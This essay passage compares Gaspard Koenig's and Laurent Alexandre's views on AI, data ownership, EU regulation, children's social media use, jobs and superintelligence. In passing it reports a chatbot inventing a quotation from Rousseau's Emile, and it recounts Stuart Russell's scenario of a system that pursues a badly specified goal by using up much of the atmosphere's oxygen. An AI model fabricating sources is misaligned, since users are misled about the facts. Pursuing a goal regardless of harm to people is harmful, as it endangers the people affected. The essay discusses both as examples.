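The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018, gives people a right to data portability. They can obtain the data they have provided to a company in machine-readable form and take it to a competitor. Koenig welcomed this right and said that data ownership would complete it. But the right does not cover what the company has inferred from the data, which is often what makes it possible to steer people. People can also withdraw their consent at any time, which is hard to reconcile with the permanent sales Koenig would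 allow. Bellanger pointed out that under such rules a buyer gets something more like a licence.

Koenig mainly complains that the GDPR makes people click "I agree" more often without letting them negotiate. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would loosen parts of the GDPR and delay parts of the AI Act. It would also require websites to respect privacy choices that users set once, for example in their browser. This is the closest EU lawmakers have come to Koenig's wallet, although it wouldn't give users ownership of their data or payment for it.

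The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of their recommendations that does not use profiling. Users can therefore opt out of profiled recommendations, but they don't get the prime directive, because they still can't write their own criteria. The platform can also keep the profiled feed as the default. In October 2025 a Dutch court ordered Meta to stop switching users back to the profiled feed after they had chosen the other one. The experiment on X suggests that leaving an algorithmic feed does not necessarily undo its effects.

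Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if these seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to make a choice they otherwise would not have made, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The ban could cover an app that tricks a confused pensioner out of his savings, but it almost certainly does not cover a film service that plays the next episode. Koenig's turnstiles are a problem precisely because each one is harmless, so a ban that requires significant harm will cover almost none of them.

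### Children and social networks

Koenig told ForkLog in 2023 that he had proposed a bill to ban social networks for under-16s. In the same answer he described a milder rule, that parents should in any case decide until the age of 15. His reason was inequality, since technology executives keep their children away from screens while working-class children may have a smartphone from the age of two.

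This can be reconciled with his position in the debate with Bellanger, where he flatly rejected the idea that the state should protect people from their own bad decisions about their data. Mill explicitly limited his defence of liberty to adults, and a child who is still learning to judge has a good claim to protection from systems designed to hold her attention. Enforcement is difficult because a platform has to check everyone's age to keep children out, and Koenig values anonymity enough to support a constitutional right to use cash. He would need a system that proves a user's age without revealing who she is.

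In July 2023 France passed a law requiring a parent's consent before a child under 15 could open a social media account, but the government did not bring it into force because it conflicted with EU law. In January 2026 the National Assembly voted for an outright ban for under-15s, which President Macron wanted in place by that September, and the bill went to the Senate. Koenig proposed the same approach, with an age limit one year higher.

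### From data to apples

Koenig's liberalism has moved further from the free market since the book. In an interview with *Valeurs Actuelles*, he said that regulation makes markets possible and that freedom should mean power over oneself rather than purchasing power (Clément, 2020). By the time of his November 2024 talk on nature and liberty, ecology had become his main subject. He says little about AI in the talk, except that it may help farming but is not the heart of the solution. He still believes that societies can choose their technologies, and that giving one up is sometimes progress. His example is the French railway replacing the unreliable sensors on its toilet taps with a pedal.

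His view of property has changed more. In 2018 he wanted to extend to data the full ownership of Roman law, which includes the right to use a thing, profit from it, and dispose of or destroy it. In the talk he argues that ownership can't be absolute. Locke thought that a man who picks an apple owns it because he has mixed his labour with nature. Koenig now asks about the bees that pollinated the tree and the worms that worked the soil, and doubts that anyone may destroy land that so many other creatures helped to make. He does not apply this to data, but years earlier Bellanger had made much the same argument to him about data, saying that what looks like one person's property exists only because of a network of others.

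## Where Koenig and Laurent Alexandre disagree

Koenig would accept less effective AI to preserve people's freedom to judge for themselves. Laurent Alexandre, a French essayist who trained as a surgeon and founded the health website Doctissimo, thinks Europe is already too far behind the United States and China to make that trade-off. His books include *L'IA va-t-elle aussi tuer la démocratie?* ("Will AI also kill democracy?"), and the magazine *The Progressive Post* has interviewed him about AI and inequality. He and Koenig do not appear to have debated each other, on Thinkerview or elsewhere, so this comparison is based on their separate statements.

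Alexandre made his case in *La Guerre des intelligences* ("The War of Intelligences"), published in 2017. In a review of the book, the neuroradiologist Picard (2018) notes that Alexandre calls intelligence "the mother of all inequalities". Alexandre fears that from the 2030s people will need a much higher IQ to compete with AI. He considers school an obsolete technology because he thinks genes determine so much before birth. He says that when a technology appears, the Americans make a business of it, the Chinese copy it and the Europeans regulate it.

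ChatGPT made Alexandre more insistent. In June 2023 he spoke at a Paris conference where Jordan Bardella, the president of the far-right National Rally, gave the closing remarks. *Relever le défi de l'intelligence artificielle en Europe*, Patriots for Europe's proceedings of the conference, reports that Alexandre announced an age of almost unlimited free intelligence. In 2025 he and the essayist Olivier Babeau published *Ne faites plus d'études* ("Stop studying"). He told de Pape in *Face à l'IA, l'université envoie nos enfants au casse-pipe* that universities are sending young people to the slaughter. He recommends teaching oneself and taking very short courses, and says that if he were 18, he would start a company immediately.

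Alexandre took this message to the National Assembly in April 2026. Chudeau and Calvez (2026), in *Création, diffusion et acquisition des connaissances*, list him and Babeau among the more than 200 people who spoke to their inquiry into AI, education and culture. He told the deputies to stop denying how powerful AI had become. He said it already outperformed experts at some intellectual work, above all programming, and criticised the engineer Luc Julia for reassuring the public.

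### The Turk, the cat and the aeroplane

Koenig thinks people overestimate AI because they see only its results. He compares it to the Chess Turk. Before each performance, the operator opened the cabinet and showed the audience only cogs, while mirrors and false compartments hid the human player. Koenig believes machine learning also hides human work, such as the labelling of cat pictures, so he describes AI as a combination of millions of human intelligences.

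To support his contrast with the child who needs to see only one cat, Koenig describes an experiment by Blaise Agüera y Arcas, an engineer at Google, who tried to make an AI reduce its many pictures to something like a concept of a cat. The result was a jumble with chaotic whiskers and what might have been a tail. For Koenig, this showed how crude the machine's method was compared with whatever happens in a child's head.

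Yann LeCun, who then led Facebook's AI research, told Koenig that artificial neural networks resemble the brain only in the way that an aeroplane's wings resemble a bird's. Engineers who copy nature too closely may fail, and Koenig cites as an example Clément Ader, who modelled a flying machine on a bat.

LeCun's comparison gives no reason to expect machines to achieve less than brains do, since an airliner can carry 300 people across an ocean without flapping its wings. Koenig claims that machines do not think as people do, and that this difference makes superintelligence and mass unemployment unlikely. The second claim could be false even if the first is true.

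Koenig gave ForkLog his fullest account of how human thought differs from machine intelligence. Human thought, he said, grows out of a living body that has evolved and has to keep itself in balance, while machine intelligence has no body and works in separate steps. In his view, it correlates the results of human labour, whereas people reason about causes. His description of the hardware is fair, but he doesn't show that a system trained on correlations can't learn to follow a causal argument.

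The process also matters more for some kinds of work than for others. In 2023 Alexandre cited a study from a JAMA medical journal as evidence that ChatGPT showed more empathy than doctors. The researchers had compared written answers to questions on an internet forum, and the evaluators preferred the chatbot's. A worried patient may well find such an answer comforting, but it isn't enough if she wants somebody to care what happens to her. Someone who wants a correct diagnosis has less reason to mind how the doctor or the machine reached it.

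### What AI could do by the end of 2026

Mathematics is a hard test for Koenig's claim about capability. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. They proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, and a computer checked the proof.

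Koenig had attributed AI's success with brain tumours to the thousands of doctors who labelled the scans. That explanation doesn't work here, because no mathematician had a solution to use as a label. The agents had learned from centuries of human mathematics, as every mathematician does.

The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, Koenig's point about hidden human labour applies to part of the achievement. Even then, the agents did much more than sort cats, because they turned the borrowed method into a complete proof.

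The proof also avoids what worried Koenig about ChatGPT, which he called the "anti-Wikipedia" because it offered knowledge without sources. He told ForkLog that while writing a book about philosophers and the earth, he asked it for philosophical remarks on compost. It produced a quotation attributed to the fourth book of Rousseau's *Emile*. Koenig read the whole volume and found nothing like it. When he complained, the chatbot apologized. A computer-checked proof needs no source, since anyone with the right software can check every step.

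But most questions are more like the one about compost. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. This difference explains the strengths and weaknesses of current systems better than Koenig's distinction between human thought and its imitation.

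The Remote Labor Index covers messier work. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded 2.5% of the time. Thirteen months later, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3% for Anthropic's best public model. Alexandre was right to tell the deputies that people underestimate the speed of progress, but the model still failed to match the professional on more than half of the projects.

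These results help assess the four futures that Alexandre described in 2023. In the first, AI would hardly improve on GPT-4, the best model at the time. In the second, it would progress fast but stop short of artificial general intelligence, which he defined as AI that surpasses humans in every respect. The third was general intelligence, and the fourth was a superintelligence millions of times more intelligent than the human brain. AI has since advanced well beyond GPT-4, which rules out the first. Fast progress without general intelligence best describes 2026, although that could change.

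Alexandre's figures for AI progress are less reliable than his view of its direction. He said that ChatGPT was gaining three IQ points a month and that GPT-4 had reached 155, a score that about one person in 8,000 exceeds. At that rate, ChatGPT would have passed 200 in the autumn of 2024, a score so rare that nobody alive would be expected to have it. IQ is designed to rank people against one another, so it can't measure a machine's progress, especially when the machine can prove a theorem but fail at a freelance job.

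### Superintelligence and the call for a pause

Koenig's chapter against superintelligence begins with the heading "No superintelligence without a superorganism". He seems to argue that a mind needs a living body, with needs of its own, before it can want anything. A program that wants nothing would have no reason to turn against us.

Stuart Russell, the computer scientist whom Koenig visited in Berkeley, argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a machine can be dangerous without any desires, as long as it is good at pursuing a goal that people have specified badly. He imagines a system that reverses ocean acidification through a chemical reaction that uses up much of the oxygen in the atmosphere. It could do this without hating anyone or having a body to keep in balance. Koenig's argument therefore works against the malevolent robots of films but does not answer Russell's concern.

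Koenig was also too quick to dismiss the open letter of March 2023, which asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He told ForkLog that relatively few AI experts had signed it and that most signatories were astrophysicists, philosophers and sociologists. But Russell and Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern neural networks, both signed it. Koenig could still disagree with them, but he would need an argument about the danger itself.

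Koenig said that he disliked moratoria "for invented reasons", but he regarded unchecked falsehoods from chatbots as a real problem. Alexandre opposes a ban because he thinks AI is so powerful. He told the conference in 2023 that if Europe banned it, French children would learn Mandarin as their first language and take French as a regional option. Both men reject a halt, but Alexandre's reason would still apply if the danger turned out to be real.

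### Jobs and degrees

Koenig doesn't expect mass unemployment. He points out that computers have beaten people at chess for decades, yet the game is more popular than ever, and that people still hold running races even though cars are faster. He told ForkLog that the only jobs to disappear will be those that are already effectively automatic. He meant what the anthropologist David Graeber called "bullshit jobs", which even the people who do them consider pointless.

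Chess is a poor guide to the labour market because its fans want to see a human play, while a company that needs a manual in Spanish usually just wants a good translation. Chudeau and Calvez identify translators and dubbing actors as particularly vulnerable to AI, and neither job is pointless. Koenig's argument works better for teachers, performers and others whose customers value dealing with a person.

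Alexandre errs in the other direction. According to Picard, he predicted in 2017 that orthodontists would disappear by 2030, once assistants could scan a patient's mouth and order clear braces from California. He also predicted that doctors would have roughly the role nurses have now, while the designers of medical software would hold the real power. These forecasts still have a few years to come true, but the deadline for another has passed. In 2023 he repeated a prediction, which he attributed to Bill Gates, that by 2025 parents would no longer rely on schoolteachers to teach their children to read.

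Economists are more cautious about such forecasts. The day after Alexandre's hearing, another Assembly committee questioned economists about AI and employment. The session's title included the questions of what people should anticipate and whether they can anticipate anything at all (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 62*, 2026).

The employment data from 2026 do not clearly support either man. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) found that in the United States, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*, the Banque de France (October 2026) reported that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no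 discernible fall in the total number of people employed. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026). Canadian employers had also hired fewer young people for jobs that AI hardly affects.

Koenig has been right so far that mass unemployment would not arrive, but he missed a problem that may be affecting people at the start of their careers. The American gap does not prove that AI is the cause, since technology companies also hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back afterwards. But employers who can give routine work to a machine have less reason to hire beginners, so AI is probably having some effect.

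Alexandre could cite the same figures as evidence that a degree no longer protects young people, but they don't support his advice to stop studying. The researchers compared occupations more exposed to AI with those less exposed, not graduates with people who skipped university. If companies want fewer junior programmers, an 18-year-old who taught himself to program will face the same shortage of jobs, with no diploma to help him into another field.

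If people need a higher IQ to compete with AI, he has another reason to keep young people in education. He says that DNA determines at least half of our intelligence. Such estimates describe differences between people in a particular population, and they don't limit how much schooling can raise everyone's score. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob, in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (2018), pooled studies of more than 600,000 people and found that each additional year of education raised IQ by roughly one to five points.

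The inquiry that heard Alexandre did not take his advice. Its chair, Roger Chudeau, and Calvez want compulsory AI courses for all students and regular certification of teachers' AI skills. Chudeau writes that nobody who appeared before the inquiry, however keen on technology, argued that AI could replace teachers. That would include Alexandre, who seems to have made more cautious claims to the deputies than he does on the covers of his books.

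### Whether Europe should race or set limits

Alexandre fears that Europeans will become dependent on American and Chinese machines, while Koenig fears their dependence on machines no matter who makes them. If a French company built the world's best recommendation system, Alexandre would see it as a triumph, but Koenig would want to know whether users could set the criteria for its recommendations.

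Koenig cites human cloning as a technology that most countries have rejected on moral grounds, even though scientists might be able to do it. He also draws on *The Dawn of Everything*, in which Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow describe early communities that had the same farming tools but lived very differently, with some settling down and others not. Koenig concludes that tools don't dictate how people live.

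Cloning is easy to refuse because a country that clones people gains little power over its neighbours. AI can make a country richer and its army stronger, which is why Alexandre's remark about Mandarin is persuasive. A farming community that kept moving could also be conquered by one that had settled and grown, which Koenig's example doesn't address.

The inquiry's two leaders disagreed on a similar question. The French Senate had passed a bill under which courts would presume that AI companies had used cultural works, which would make it easier for artists to claim payment. Chudeau opposed it and compared such legal barriers to the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940. He thought France would protect its culture better by becoming a power in the AI industry. Céline Calvez, who wrote the main report, recommended that the Assembly continue with the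 bill.

Koenig and Alexandre both overstate the conflict between racing in AI and setting limits on it. Europe could let people write the criteria for their own film recommendations without slowing a laboratory that works on mathematics or medicine. Alexandre's objection is strongest against Koenig's wider plan for data ownership, which is harder to reconcile with a race.

Both men worry about manipulation. In the 2017 book, Alexandre warned that our freedom of thought, memories and convictions would all become open to manipulation, and he ended by urging his children to be as free and autonomous as possible. Koenig could agree with all of this, but he expects the manipulation to come from ordinary things like a list of suggested films.

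Both also expect AI to widen the gap between a well-educated minority and everyone else. Alexandre imagines two humanities, one with an extremely high IQ and another that needs a special welfare benefit for its "cognitive inferiority". He attributes much of the gap to genes. Koenig blames upbringing, above all unequal screen time, which led him to propose keeping under-16s off social networks. If Koenig is right, Alexandre's advice to leave university and learn alone would mostly suit young people who already have books, quiet and encouragement at home.
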